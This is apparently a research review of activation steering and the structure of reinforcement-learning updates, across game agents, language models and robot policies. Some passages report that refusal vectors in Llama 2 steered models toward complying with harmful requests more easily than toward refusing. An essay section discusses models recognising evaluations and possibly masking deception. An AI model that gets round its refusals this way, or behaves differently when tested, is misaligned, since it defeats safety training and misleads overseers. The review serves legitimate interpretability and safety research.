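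The best setting made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. It applied the vector after layer 13, at half the average length of the activations there, which is a large change. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.5%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. With the same setting, the network solved 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose the setting.

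Sandmann and colleagues put fifty random directions through the same selection procedure. They show the average solve rate for these directions only as a curve, and three of the four safety-related vectors clearly beat it at every layer. This comparison covers the general puzzles, so there is no random baseline for the 71.7% figure. Vectors for some other chess concepts also beat the random directions, but by less.

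Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than uncover hidden solutions. This is another reason for caution, because puzzles tend to reward bold moves, and making the network bolder would raise its score on them even if it played whole games worse.

The forgotten puzzles show an obstacle to steering that did not appear in the maze agent. Later layers can override a plan even when it is readable in the network and influences behavior. Strengthening the plan may then achieve little unless the researcher also weakens whatever competes with it. Steering at layer 2 worked almost as well as steering at layer 13, but in the puzzles that layer-2 steering recovered, about three-quarters of the gain appeared only in the final layer, because the steering had mainly weakened the override.

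The researchers could steer the override too, once they had guessed what it was. Guessing was easier in chess because engine programmers had already written down dozens of relevant concepts. The Sokoban researchers could define their concepts from the rules of the game. There is no such list for a policy that handles many kinds of task, and the concepts that matter may change from one task to the next.

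### Combining vectors in game-playing agents

The Leela study steered with one concept at a time, but Bush and colleagues combined vectors. Their route experiments used "never" vectors on some squares and a direction vector on another. In a separate set of 200 levels, the agent had to move a box out of the way before entering a corridor, and it solved none of them without extra time to plan. Adding a vector for the agent's step, a vector for the box's push, or both let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. The two vectors worked best in different layers. In layer 2, the agent vector was highly successful and the box vector did no better than random vectors, while in layer 3 the box vector worked much better than the agent vector. Both vectors were part of the same plan, so this test of composition was as easy as the maze agent's.

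The later Sokoban study also edited the box and agent channels together. This succeeded in 88.1% of cases, compared with 86.3% for the box channels alone, a difference within the margin of error.

*Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) begins by showing why subtracting activations can fail in an agent that has no memory. In a small grid with two routes to the goal, the activations at the fork are the same whichever way the agent goes next, so the difference between them is zero. Averaging activations over whole journeys gives a vector that describes where the agent ends up, but adding it barely changed the probability of the upper route, from 43% to 41%. The maze agent's cheese vector avoided this problem because the two mazes looked different from the start.

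Their alternative uses the gradient of the action itself:

v = E[(G − b) ∇ₕ log π(a | o)],

where G is the reward that followed action a, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and the gradient shows how to change the activations h to make that action more likely. This vector raised the probability of the upper route to 82%.

Poupart and colleagues then made a separate vector for each of three chess tactics (forks, pins and skewers). They used Maia, a network trained to imitate human players, without reinforcement learning. On average, each vector alone multiplied the probability of the correct move in puzzles about its own tactic by about 1.5, and all three together multiplied it by about 2.2. Every tactic gained at least as much from the combination as from its own vector alone.

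That is better than additive composition requires, since a vector for pins should do nothing for forks. This is probably because the three vectors overlap. All of them favour strong tactical moves, so adding them may mostly push harder in one shared direction. The experiment shows that compatible vectors can reinforce each other, but it doesn't test whether an operator can set separate behaviours independently.

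## What reinforcement learning changes inside large models

The Sokoban and chess researchers needed a list of concepts before they could steer their models. With a large language model, researchers can instead start from the change that reinforcement learning made. If that change is simple enough, they might control the model by applying it more or less strongly. Several groups have found that it is surprisingly simple. One vector per layer can reproduce much of it, and the weights move along a nearly straight line during training. This is the strongest evidence so far that large trained policies have simple structure, but it does not yet show that they can be controlled.

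### Training vectors instead of weights

Ordinary RLVR adjusts all of a model's weights. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) introduced a version that freezes them and trains only steering vectors. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used the same method to find out what these vectors do. Each layer gets its own vector, which starts at zero and acts on every token of every problem. With all of these vectors, a model can be as accurate on maths problems as a fully trained one.

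The method is closely related to the policy-gradient vectors that Poupart and colleagues used in their small grid. Their formula gives the direction in which a small change to the activations raises the expected reward fastest. This is essentially the first training step of Sinii and colleagues' method, which takes many such steps, whereas Poupart and colleagues take one and then choose its length. In the grid, one step nearly matched fine-tuning. It raised the probability of the upper route to 80% using 32 numbers, compared with 83% for fine-tuning all 484 weights to change the policy by about the same amount. Poupart and colleagues also used these vectors to change the behaviour of teams in simulated football, and the effects carried over to other opponents.

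### What the trained vectors do

Some of the improvement in maths comes from starting the answer with a better word. When Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it closed more than half of the gap between the original model and the fully trained one. Because no layers follow, this vector can only shift the scores of the next token. It mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the unmodified model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

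In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured opening was "Step", and the vector closed only a modest part of the gap. When the model always chose its most probable token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, plausibly because the vector is still applied after the first word and disturbs the rest of the answer.

A vector one layer earlier did more. In the Qwen model, it acted mainly through the last layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, and hardly changed how information moved between tokens. It made words about working through a problem more likely ("calculations" over "solution"), along with the symbols that begin comments in Python code.

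The network doesn't seem to have a single "reasoning direction" running through it. The effect of an early vector drifted as it passed through later layers, until it was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at those layers. No vector at a single layer performed as well as vectors at all layers when the model sampled its answers at random in the usual way, although several did when it always chose the most probable token.

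The vectors also depend on the model they were trained in. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. In the 7B models, the same transfer gave 55%. Vectors from the maths version of the 7B model made the instruction-tuned version perform worse than it did with no vectors.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning with an even smaller change. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by training only 13 numbers with reinforcement learning. These numbers control a change to the weights, so they are not a steering vector. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, too few to store much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability, and training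 got the model to use it. Supervised training on worked solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same accuracy.

### How much a fixed vector can reproduce

*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* compared vectors with two larger kinds of update in Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and in two models from another family, of 1.5 and 7 billion. The researchers first trained a "teacher" with RLVR on maths, science, code or instruction following. They then trained the original model, before RLVR, to match the teacher's token probabilities (distillation). They either trained all the weights, trained LoRA adapters (small, low-rank additions to the weight matrices), or froze the weights and trained one vector for each of 16 layers. Reinforcement learning shaped these vectors only indirectly, through the teacher.

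The vectors recovered more than 85% of the teacher's gain on most tasks. LoRA did about as well as full training. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the vectors contain 40,960 numbers in total, about one for every 100,000 weights.

This worked only when the teacher was close to the student. With teachers that had not come from reinforcement learning, the vectors did much worse, and some runs collapsed. When the gap between teacher and student was wide, full training did best, followed by LoRA and then the vectors, probably because a vector makes the same correction for every input, while the other two methods can vary it.

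The vectors also did poorly near the output, where few layers remain to turn a fixed push into an effect that suits the context. To test this explanation, the researchers let the strength of the push vary from token to token:

h′ = h + g(a·h) b,

where b is the direction of the push and g turns the reading a·h into a strength. This improved the result at all four late layers they tested. A version with the same number of parameters but a constant strength didn't reproduce the improvement. In late layers, then, the right coefficient depends on the token, and no single setting will suit them all.

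A successful vector may not be the direction the model itself uses, either. The researchers trained eight sets of vectors on science questions, each set perpendicular to all the earlier ones. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth still reached 62.0%. Sinii and colleagues found that perpendicular vectors performed worse than the original at the two layers they tried, but they steered only one layer at a time.

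For all these vectors, only 1% to 2% of the squared length lies in the tenth of directions along which the model's activations normally vary most, compared with 10% for a random vector. Anyone who searched only those directions for ways to steer a model would probably miss these vectors.

### Robot policies

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, were the first to steer such models through their internal concepts. They chose neurons whose outputs correspond to words such as "fast" or "slow" and held those neurons at a fixed value. In a simulated robot run by the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA, the "fast" neurons produced, on average, 28% larger movements than the "slow" ones, though the effect ranged from negligible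 to large depending on the settings. The concepts evidently still influence movement even though the model no longer produces words. But these models learned by imitating demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning changes.

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, studied that directly. Their robot policies start from random noise and refine it into a short sequence of movements over a few steps. One component receives only the number of the current step, and outputs vectors that modify the activations in the rest of the movement network. One of these vectors, the shift b, is simply added. It doesn't depend on the camera image or the instruction, so the change that reinforcement learning makes to it,

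Δb = b_RL − b_base,

is already a steering vector. Oh and colleagues added αΔb to the policy as it was before reinforcement learning, at every layer and step, and left everything else alone. The table gives the percentage of simulated tasks that one policy, π0.5, completed. The Goal, Object and Spatial tests belong to a benchmark called LIBERO.

| Test | Before RL | After RL | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | Best share of the gain |
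|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Goal | 82.8 | 93.6 | 88.2 | 84.4 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 50.0% |
| LIBERO Object | 95.4 | 99.2 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 89.5% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 85.0 | 96.6 | 86.4 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 60.3% |
| ManiSkill | 42.2 | 89.1 | 48.4 | 55.3 | 57.5 | 63.8 | 46.1% |
| MetaWorld | 42.8 | 69.2 | 56.4 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 57.2 | 62.9% |

On the three LIBERO tests, the shift recovered between 50% and 89.5% of the gain. The 89.5% represents 3.4 of a possible 3.8 points, which is less impressive than the 16.6 points gained on MetaWorld. These percentages use the best of four coefficients (α), between 0.5 and 2, for each test. With α = 1, which matches the amount that reinforcement learning itself added, the shift recovered only 15% of the gain on Goal and 28% on ManiSkill. On Goal, coefficients of 1.5 and 2 left the policy worse than it was before reinforcement learning,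 so an operator who chose a coefficient without seeing these scores could easily do harm.

The component as a whole accounts for much more than the shift does. When Oh and colleagues kept the component's trained weights and reset the attention and feed-forward weights to their earlier values, π0.5 still scored 87.5% on ManiSkill, close to the full policy's 89.1%. Another robot model, GR00T N1.5, fell much further short of its full policy. Reinforcement learning had raised its LIBERO score from 54.4% to 90.3%, but it scored only 61.3% with the component's trained weights alone.

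Reinforcement learning may not be the reason the change is so simple. If a policy refines its movements in five steps, this component receives only five different inputs, so a few directions are enough to describe any change to its outputs. Oh et al. found similarly simple updates when they trained a policy by imitation on the same few steps.

### A nearly straight path through the weights

The evidence so far compares a model before and after training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, looked at what happens in between. They took saved copies of a model from successive points in training and fitted a straight line to each weight:

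θ_t ≈ θ_0 + t·d,

where t is the number of training steps and d is a fixed direction. They measured the fit by R², the share of a weight's variation over time that the line accounts for. Depending on the model and the training method, the median weight had an R² of 0.73 to 0.87. In a supervised run it was only 0.43, although that run used a learning rate 1,000 times higher than most of the RLVR runs.

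Wang and colleagues explain the straightness by the noise in the reward. RLVR usually rewards or penalises a whole answer at once, so a good step gets a penalty if a later mistake spoils the result. Over many answers, these accidents cancel out, and what remains is a steady push towards the patterns that succeed most often. On the assumption that the weights don't move far, they show that each update is approximately

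√(p/(1 − p)) · v,

where p is the current success rate and v is the average gradient of the answers that were already successful at the start. The direction v stays the same throughout. As a test, they added random noise to supervised training, and the median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58. Too much noise lowered it again.

If this explanation is right, RLVR mostly strengthens what a model could already do some of the time. That would also explain why 13 numbers, or the word "To", can have such a large effect.

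### Two results called "rank one"

A matrix has rank one if it is a single column multiplied by a single row. Any larger matrix is a sum of such pieces, and the largest piece may describe most of it. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, split the change in each weight matrix in this way:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where σ₁ is the size of the largest piece. They discarded everything except that piece and scaled it up to the size of the whole change. In models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, this preserved about 99% of the reasoning performance gained through reinforcement learning. Changes from supervised training needed many more pieces.

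Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, use the same term for a different property. They wrote all the changes in one weight matrix at step t as a single long list of numbers, and looked for the one direction v that best describes the whole path:

θ_t ≈ θ_0 + c_t v.

The path is then "rank one" if it stays close to a line, even if v, turned back into a matrix, has many pieces. Cai and colleagues' result describes the form of the change at one moment, so the path could still bend over time. In three models of up to 8 billion parameters, each trained for 500 steps, Wei and colleagues found that the coefficient c_t grew almost linearly with t, with R² above 0.98 for most of the weight matrices.

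That figure is weaker evidence than it appears. If every training step moved the weights in a random direction in a space with many dimensions, the coefficient along the best single direction would follow a quarter of a sine wave, sin(πt/2T), where T is the length of the run. A straight line fits that curve with an R² of about 0.96, so a high R² along a direction chosen to fit the path does not prove that the path is straight.

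Prediction is a better test, because nobody can predict the later steps of a random walk from the earlier ones. Wei and colleagues fitted the direction and the line to the first 15% to 20% of training, then extended the line to step 500. The scores below are for MATH, a set of competition-style math problems.

| Model | Before RLVR | After 500 steps | Predicted from early steps | Training used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
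| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 20% |

The predicted models perform almost as well as the real ones, or slightly better. But much of the improvement comes early. For the smallest model, the version predicted for step 100 already scored 67.8%, and extending the line over the next 400 steps added only 3.8 points.

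### The objection that the path bends

In *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) dispute that the path is straight enough to extend in this way. They fitted lines to the first ten saved copies of each of four models, keeping only the largest component of each change, and predicted the next five copies. For more than half of the parameter updates, the line predicted the later values worse than their average would have (R² below zero). They therefore trained a separate network to predict a curved path, which reduced the computation needed for training by about 37.5%.

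The two findings can both be true. A weight may move so little over five saved copies that noise hides its trend, but far enough over hundreds of steps for the trend to show. Wei and colleagues also describe the path of the raw weights as curved and claim a straight line only for the coefficient along the best direction. When they tried curves for that coefficient, a polynomial reduced the model's score to almost zero, and a neural network did about as well as the line.

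Even a good straight-line extrapolation eventually fails, because small errors in its direction grow with distance. When Wang and colleagues extended a line through steps 0 and 300, accuracy on a maths competition peaked at around step 900 and then fell. To address this, they alternated 20 steps of real training with 100 extrapolated steps, and 180 real steps then matched the accuracy of an ordinary run after 1,100. They expect the path to bend if the mix of training problems changes during the run, and they found that it stops being straight when the model's answers lose nearly all their variety, a common failure late in training.

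### Does simple structure give control?

Three properties are easy to run together here:

- A straight training path means that the weights keep moving in the same direction.
- A low-rank update means that a few simple pieces describe the change.
- A proportional response means that doubling a coefficient doubles the change in behaviour.

Only a proportional response is a form of control, and the other two don't guarantee it. Consider a tiny network with two weights, a and b, and the output

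y = a · max(0, b).

Both weights start at −1 and rise by 0.01 at every training step, so they follow a straight path. Each weight is a one-by-one matrix, so no update could have a lower rank. Yet the output is 0 at steps 0 and 100, 1 at step 200 and 4 at step 300. An operator who moved the weights along this path would see no effect for the first 100 steps and then a rapidly growing one.

A proportional response also doesn't require either of the other properties, because any smooth network responds almost proportionally to a small enough push in any direction, including a random one. Reinforcement learning supplies a direction that improves performance on a task, and the practical question is how far one can move along it before the response levels off or reverses.

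Token probabilities come closest to a proportional response. Wang and colleagues tracked the log-probability of each token in fixed pieces of reasoning during training. Most changed roughly linearly, with a median R² of 0.73 to 0.84, and tokens such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely. Accuracy is rarely as linear. When Cai and colleagues multiplied the largest piece of the update by different coefficients, performance rose quickly, levelled off and peaked at about 0.7 of the full strength. The accuracy of Wang and colleagues' extrapolated models also rose and then fell, as did the robot scores on Goal, Spatial and MetaWorld. On Object and ManiSkill, the scores were highest at the largest coefficient tested. The gain was roughly proportional only on ManiSkill, at 6.2, 13.1, 15.3 and 21.6 points for coefficients of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.

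Poupart and colleagues offer a way to choose the coefficient without trying many values. For small pushes, the difference between the old and new action probabilities (measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) is approximately ½α²vᵀFv. The matrix F describes how sensitive those probabilities are to each direction in the activations. To change the policy by a chosen amount ε, the operator sets

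α = √(2ε / vᵀFv).

In the grid, a target of 0.1 produced a measured difference of 0.097. For a single input, √(vᵀFv) is what Shafran and Geva call capacity, so the formula uses a smaller coefficient where the output is more sensitive. The formula controls how much the policy changes, but not whether it changes in the intended way.

The training direction also combines everything the reward encouraged, from the opening word of a response to the habit of checking an answer. Scaling it up or down moves the model along one line between its states before and after training, so an operator can't use it to make the model more cautious without also affecting its mathematics. Changing caution alone would require a separate direction for caution and a test that the mathematics stayed the same.

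### The largest models and the longest runs

The largest models in these studies have 32 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues tested the straight path in Qwen2.5-32B, and Cai and colleagues tested the low-rank update in models up to that size. The comparison of trained vectors with LoRA and full training only covers models up to 14 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues note that models above 100 billion parameters are untested.

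The longest run, in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, lasted 2,000 steps. Ordinary training eventually collapsed at every learning rate the researchers tried. Before it collapsed, the changes in the activations began to spread into the directions along which activations normally vary most. The researchers kept the longest run stable by detecting this spread and removing that part of the training signal, so they partly imposed the structure seen in that run.

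Without such help, the longest runs that Wang and colleagues use for comparison last 1,200 steps. Their own training runs took about 2,000 GPU-hours each, one-fiftieth as many as the longest run Khatri and colleagues reported for an 8-billion-parameter model. The tasks are also narrow, since almost all the large models in these studies, apart from the robot policies, learned to give a single answer that a program can check. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* leaves open whether its results hold for agents that act over many turns.

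## Whether steering weakens as models grow

Researchers who have compared steering across model sizes have found different results. In Meta's Llama 2 models, steering had less effect as the number of parameters rose. In Pythia, a family of open research models, more concepts looked steerable in larger models. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, an apparent increase in steerability with size disappeared when the researchers changed how they measured it. The three groups steered different behaviours, chose the steering strength in different ways, and used different definitions of "steerable".

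### Llama 2: a curve through three points

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tested the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each question contained a harmful request, such as help with stealing money, and two possible answers, one refusing and one complying. The researchers made a refusal vector from many such questions, added it at one layer at a time, and recorded how much the model's choice of answer changed. They then fitted a curve to the largest effect in each model:

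y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x),

where x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives an effect of 0.21 at 7 billion, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. More than half of the effect disappears between the two smaller models, and then hardly anything changes while the model becomes five times larger. Even taken at face value, the curve predicts that steering levels off at 0.081, however large the model gets.

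There is little reason to trust the formula. It has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to three models, so it can pass exactly through almost any three points that fall and then flatten out. There was no fourth model to test it on. If y is a change in probability, as the method implies, the formula also fails for models with fewer than about 2.3 billion parameters, because it gives values above 1, which are impossible.

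Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. They may be right, but they tested only one vector length per model and list longer vectors as a next step, so the 70-billion model may have needed a longer one. Steering towards compliance also worked better than steering towards refusal at every size. They think safety training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal, leaving more room to steer them towards compliance. A similar ceiling could also help explain why steering weakens with size, if larger chat models are more confident in their answers before steering.

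### Pythia: more concepts within reach

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to predict whether a steering vector would work. The predictor uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the logit lens shows whether "France" is already the most probable next token at that layer. A concept's linear accessibility at a layer is the share of prompts for which the correct token ranks first.

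Accessibility should predict steering because the path from a late layer to the output is roughly linear. Adding a vector d to the activations therefore changes the token scores by about what the output layer would produce from d alone. If that change favours the target word, steering should raise the word's probability. If accessibility is low but a small trained network can still recover the answer from the activations, the information is present, but steering with a simple difference vector can't use it. If the trained network also fails, Billa expects no steering method to work at that layer.

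Ordinary linear probes did not help choose a layer. In Gemma-2-2B they were more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet vectors added at early layers had no effect. Accessibility did much better. Across 23 or 24 two-way concepts, such as Europe or Asia, its rank correlation with the best steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Some of that correlation comes from the many concepts that score almost zero on both measures. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, it was only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but it stayed above 0.8 in the other three.

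Billa then compared five sizes of Pythia:

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean peak accessibility | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Concepts counted as steerable, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean rise in the target word's probability (percentage points) | 1.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

A concept counts as steerable in this table if its peak accessibility is above 0.1, so the count is a prediction. The measured effects, in the bottom row, follow a less regular pattern. The largest model responded about three times as strongly as the smallest, but the 410-million-parameter model had already reached that level, and the response did not grow steadily in larger models.

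The number of concepts above the threshold probably rises because larger models answer more prompts correctly. Billa found that accessibility is high mainly on those prompts. This gives an operator more concepts to steer, but it doesn't show that each one has become easier to steer.

### The same coefficient can be a different push

Billa added each difference vector at its natural length, which makes the effects hard to compare between model sizes. A transformer layer rescales its input to a standard length before processing it, so a vector's effect depends roughly on its length relative to the activations it is added to, and both lengths differ from model to model.

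Two hypothetical models respond equally to steering. In both, the effect is ten times the relative push, which is the length of the push divided by the length of the activations.

| | Length of activations | Length of vector | Relative push at α = 1 | Effect at α = 1 | Effect at a relative push of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 6 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Model B | 100 | 27 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 2 |

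With a coefficient of 1, Model B looks more than twice as steerable as Model A. The difference disappears when both models get the same relative push, which takes a coefficient of 1.67 in Model A and 0.74 in Model B. Using the same raw coefficient for both would therefore make steerability falsely appear to rise with size if B is the larger model, or to fall if A is.

The relative pushes of 0.12 and 0.27 are real. They are the extremes that Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and they had no orderly relation to size. The researchers therefore replaced the raw coefficient with a fraction c of the activations' length:

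h′ = h + c‖h‖d̂,

where d̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. They steered towards 24 concepts, such as Paris, and measured how far words for the target gained in log-probability over words for a paired concept, such as Tokyo.

Steering seemed to improve steadily with model size when the researchers used raw coefficients, steered at one fixed layer, and measured the probability of a single target token. Changing any one of these three choices removed the trend. The choice of units is therefore only part of the explanation, because the trend also lost statistical significance when the researchers kept raw coefficients and a fixed layer but measured the contrast between paired concepts instead.

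The choice of layer could make steering seem to weaken sharply as models grow. At a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, the share of concepts that passed all the tests was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, from the smallest model to the largest. When Wu and colleagues instead used some of the concepts to choose the layer and strength, then tested those settings on the rest, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%.

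Steering worked best at a layer about 80% of the way through every model. This was the deepest of the three layers tested in the main search, so the best layer may be deeper still. Ali and colleagues found that the best layer for refusal was about 40% of the way through. Late layers may suit vectors that promote particular words, while a decision about whether to help has to be influenced earlier.

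After these corrections, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Wu and colleagues conclude that there is no detectable trend, but warn that a moderate rise remains possible. Their interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only the choice of concepts. Each model is also a separate training run, and the average effects vary erratically: 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1 in order of size. An ordinary regression on those five averages gives almost the same slope, but its interval runs from about −3.7 to +4.3, which is compatible with either a steep decline or a steep rise.

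The audit also covered five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and steering had a clear effect in all of them. But in three of four families, the effect was weaker than in the next smaller model. It fell from 13.1 to 4.9 between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, from 11.0 to 4.5 between the 8- and 70-billion Llama 3.1 models, and from 7.0 to 5.5 between the 8- and 24-billion Mistral models. In Gemma 2 it rose slightly, from 21.0 to 22.9. To save computation, the researchers tried only six combinations of layer and strength in the large models, compared with fifteen in the small ones, so they may have missed the best settings. They don't claim a trend, but the drop is a reason to repeat the full search on large models.

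### Why the steering window exists

The best strength varied between the Qwen3 models too, and beyond it the effect declined. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain this rise and fall with a simplified language model that turns each context into a vector and reads the next token from it linearly. If this model has learned its training data perfectly, steering changes the probability of a token z to

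p_α(z) ∝ p(z)·e^(αM(z)),

where M(z) measures how much likelier the token is in contexts that express the concept than in contexts that don't. A token's probability rises with α as long as its M is above the average for the tokens the model is currently likely to produce. But steering raises that average too, so most tokens eventually fall behind it and become less likely again.

Suppose that three words start with probabilities of 1%, 9% and 90% and have M values of 2, 1 and 0. At a coefficient of 2, the middle word rises to 32%. At 5, it falls to 6%, and the word with the highest M reaches 94%. A model in that state repeats itself. The steering window lies between the coefficient at which words for the concept become common and the one at which a few of them take nearly all the probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the peaks shift with the prompt, so no single coefficient is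 best for every prompt. They checked the predicted curves on eleven language models.

The theory doesn't mention model size, but it suggests how size could matter. For a false answer f and a true answer t, the formula gives

p_α(f)/p_α(t) = p(f)/p(t) · e^(α(M(f) − M(t))).

If the unsteered model gives the true answer 100 times the probability of the false one, the two become equally likely when α reaches 4.6/(M(f) − M(t)). If the ratio is 10,000 to 1, α has to be twice as large. A larger model often gives true answers higher odds, which would raise the lower edge of the window, and nothing in the formula raises the upper edge to match. The window would then narrow for facts to which the model gives high odds, but not necessarily for questions where it gives both answers similar probabilities. This inference rests on a very simple mathematical model, and nobody has tested it directly.

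The upper edge also depends on how much damage the operator will accept. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set an explicit limit on damage for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj first chose a layer by its effect on the behaviour. Next, from a fixed set of coefficients, Raj chose the most effective one that kept the loss of accuracy on each of three general benchmarks within the limit, even at the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval. Raj then tested these settings, unchanged, on new questions.

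With a budget of one percentage point, 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within budget on the new questions. The figure was 72.7% with three points and 76.8% with five. The one-point budget may be too strict for the size of the test. Two of the three benchmarks had 1,500 new questions each. If a vector flipped 5% of the answers on one of them, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.1 points, so a vector that did no net harm could exceed the one-point budget by chance.

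### The forecast that steering may soon stop working

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an online essay from 2026, predicts that steering with a single vector will stop working as models become more capable. Its author expects these models to get better at recovering from weak steering, while strong steering will still damage them. Eventually no coefficient would be large enough to have a lasting effect and small enough to leave the model competent.

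The author is mainly worried about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because safety researchers use steering to suppress it. The essay dates the first real signs of this to Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. By February 2026, the testing organisation Apollo Research could not rule out that it partly explained Claude Opus 4.6's low rates of deception. By analogy, the author thinks resistance to steering could develop as quickly. The direct evidence for this forecast is a small experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models, which the author had Claude carry out.

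The experiment tried to make the models say that a caracara, which is a kind of falcon, is an owl. Claude made a vector towards "owl" from a pair of sentences, one calling the caracara an owl and the other a hawk. It added this vector at various strengths while asking the models what type of bird a caracara is, and also while they answered five simple Python questions. The smaller models answered "owl" at strengths that left their coding mostly intact. The larger ones became incoherent before they answered "owl", so no strength worked for them. In further tests on the three smallest models, using a question about Canberra and one about planets, the range of usable strengths again narrowed as size increased.

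With only five coding questions, each failure lowers the capability score by 20 points, so the estimate of the window's upper edge is very rough. Each vector also came from a single pair of words. The caracara vector contrasts two wrong answers, so there is no particular reason to expect it to push the model away from "falcon". But the vectors for the other two questions contrasted a wrong answer with the right one and showed the same trend, which makes the trend harder to dismiss.

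One reader compared the method to "14th-century surgery" and asked why steering techniques couldn't improve as models do. Another recommended steering at more layers and asking more varied questions. The author agreed that better methods deserve a proper test and said the essay was meant to point out a problem, not solve it. But the author added that safety would then depend on someone finding a new method for each generation of models, which is worse than having solved the problem once.

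False facts may also be a special case. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, so a single intervention is less likely to override them. A model's guess that it is being tested is less certain than its knowledge of birds, and may be easier to change. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about steering dispositions such as caution or honesty, the subject of Turner's conjecture.

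Some evidence on better methods comes from the same family of models. *AntiPaSTO* trains an adjustable change to the weights instead of adding a vector. Its developer said that tests on Gemma 3 up to 12 billion parameters had shown no clear limit. The published scores for honesty steering are less consistent. With default settings, they fell from 38.7 at 270 million parameters to 31.2 at 1 billion and 5.5 at 4 billion. After a search for better settings, the best 12-billion run reached 43.9.

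The paper attributes the earlier fall to the greater effort spent on tuning the small models. That is plausible, though it compares the best of several exploratory runs with default results. Large Gemma models can evidently be steered this way after a search. Llama-3.1-8B, which is smaller than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, reached only 9.4 even after a search, and plain vector addition scored zero on the same test in the 1-billion-parameter model, so size can't be the whole explanation.

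Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, also found that training helps. Their method trains an intervention to make the model prefer replies that express a concept or, when the aim is suppression, replies that avoid it. On Gemma models from 2 to 27 billion parameters, it beat earlier interventions trained only to predict suitable text. It also narrowed the gap with prompting, which still worked better for introducing a concept.

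### Which claims about size survive

Differences between model families can easily hide an effect of size. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on tasks such as giving antonyms and naming capitals. They used function vectors, each of which is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads while a model reads worked examples. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples should make the model do the task. With default settings, only 20% of the combinations of model and task reached 90% of the accuracy that the model achieved with five examples. Searching for better settings raised that share to 52%. The results had almost no pattern across models.

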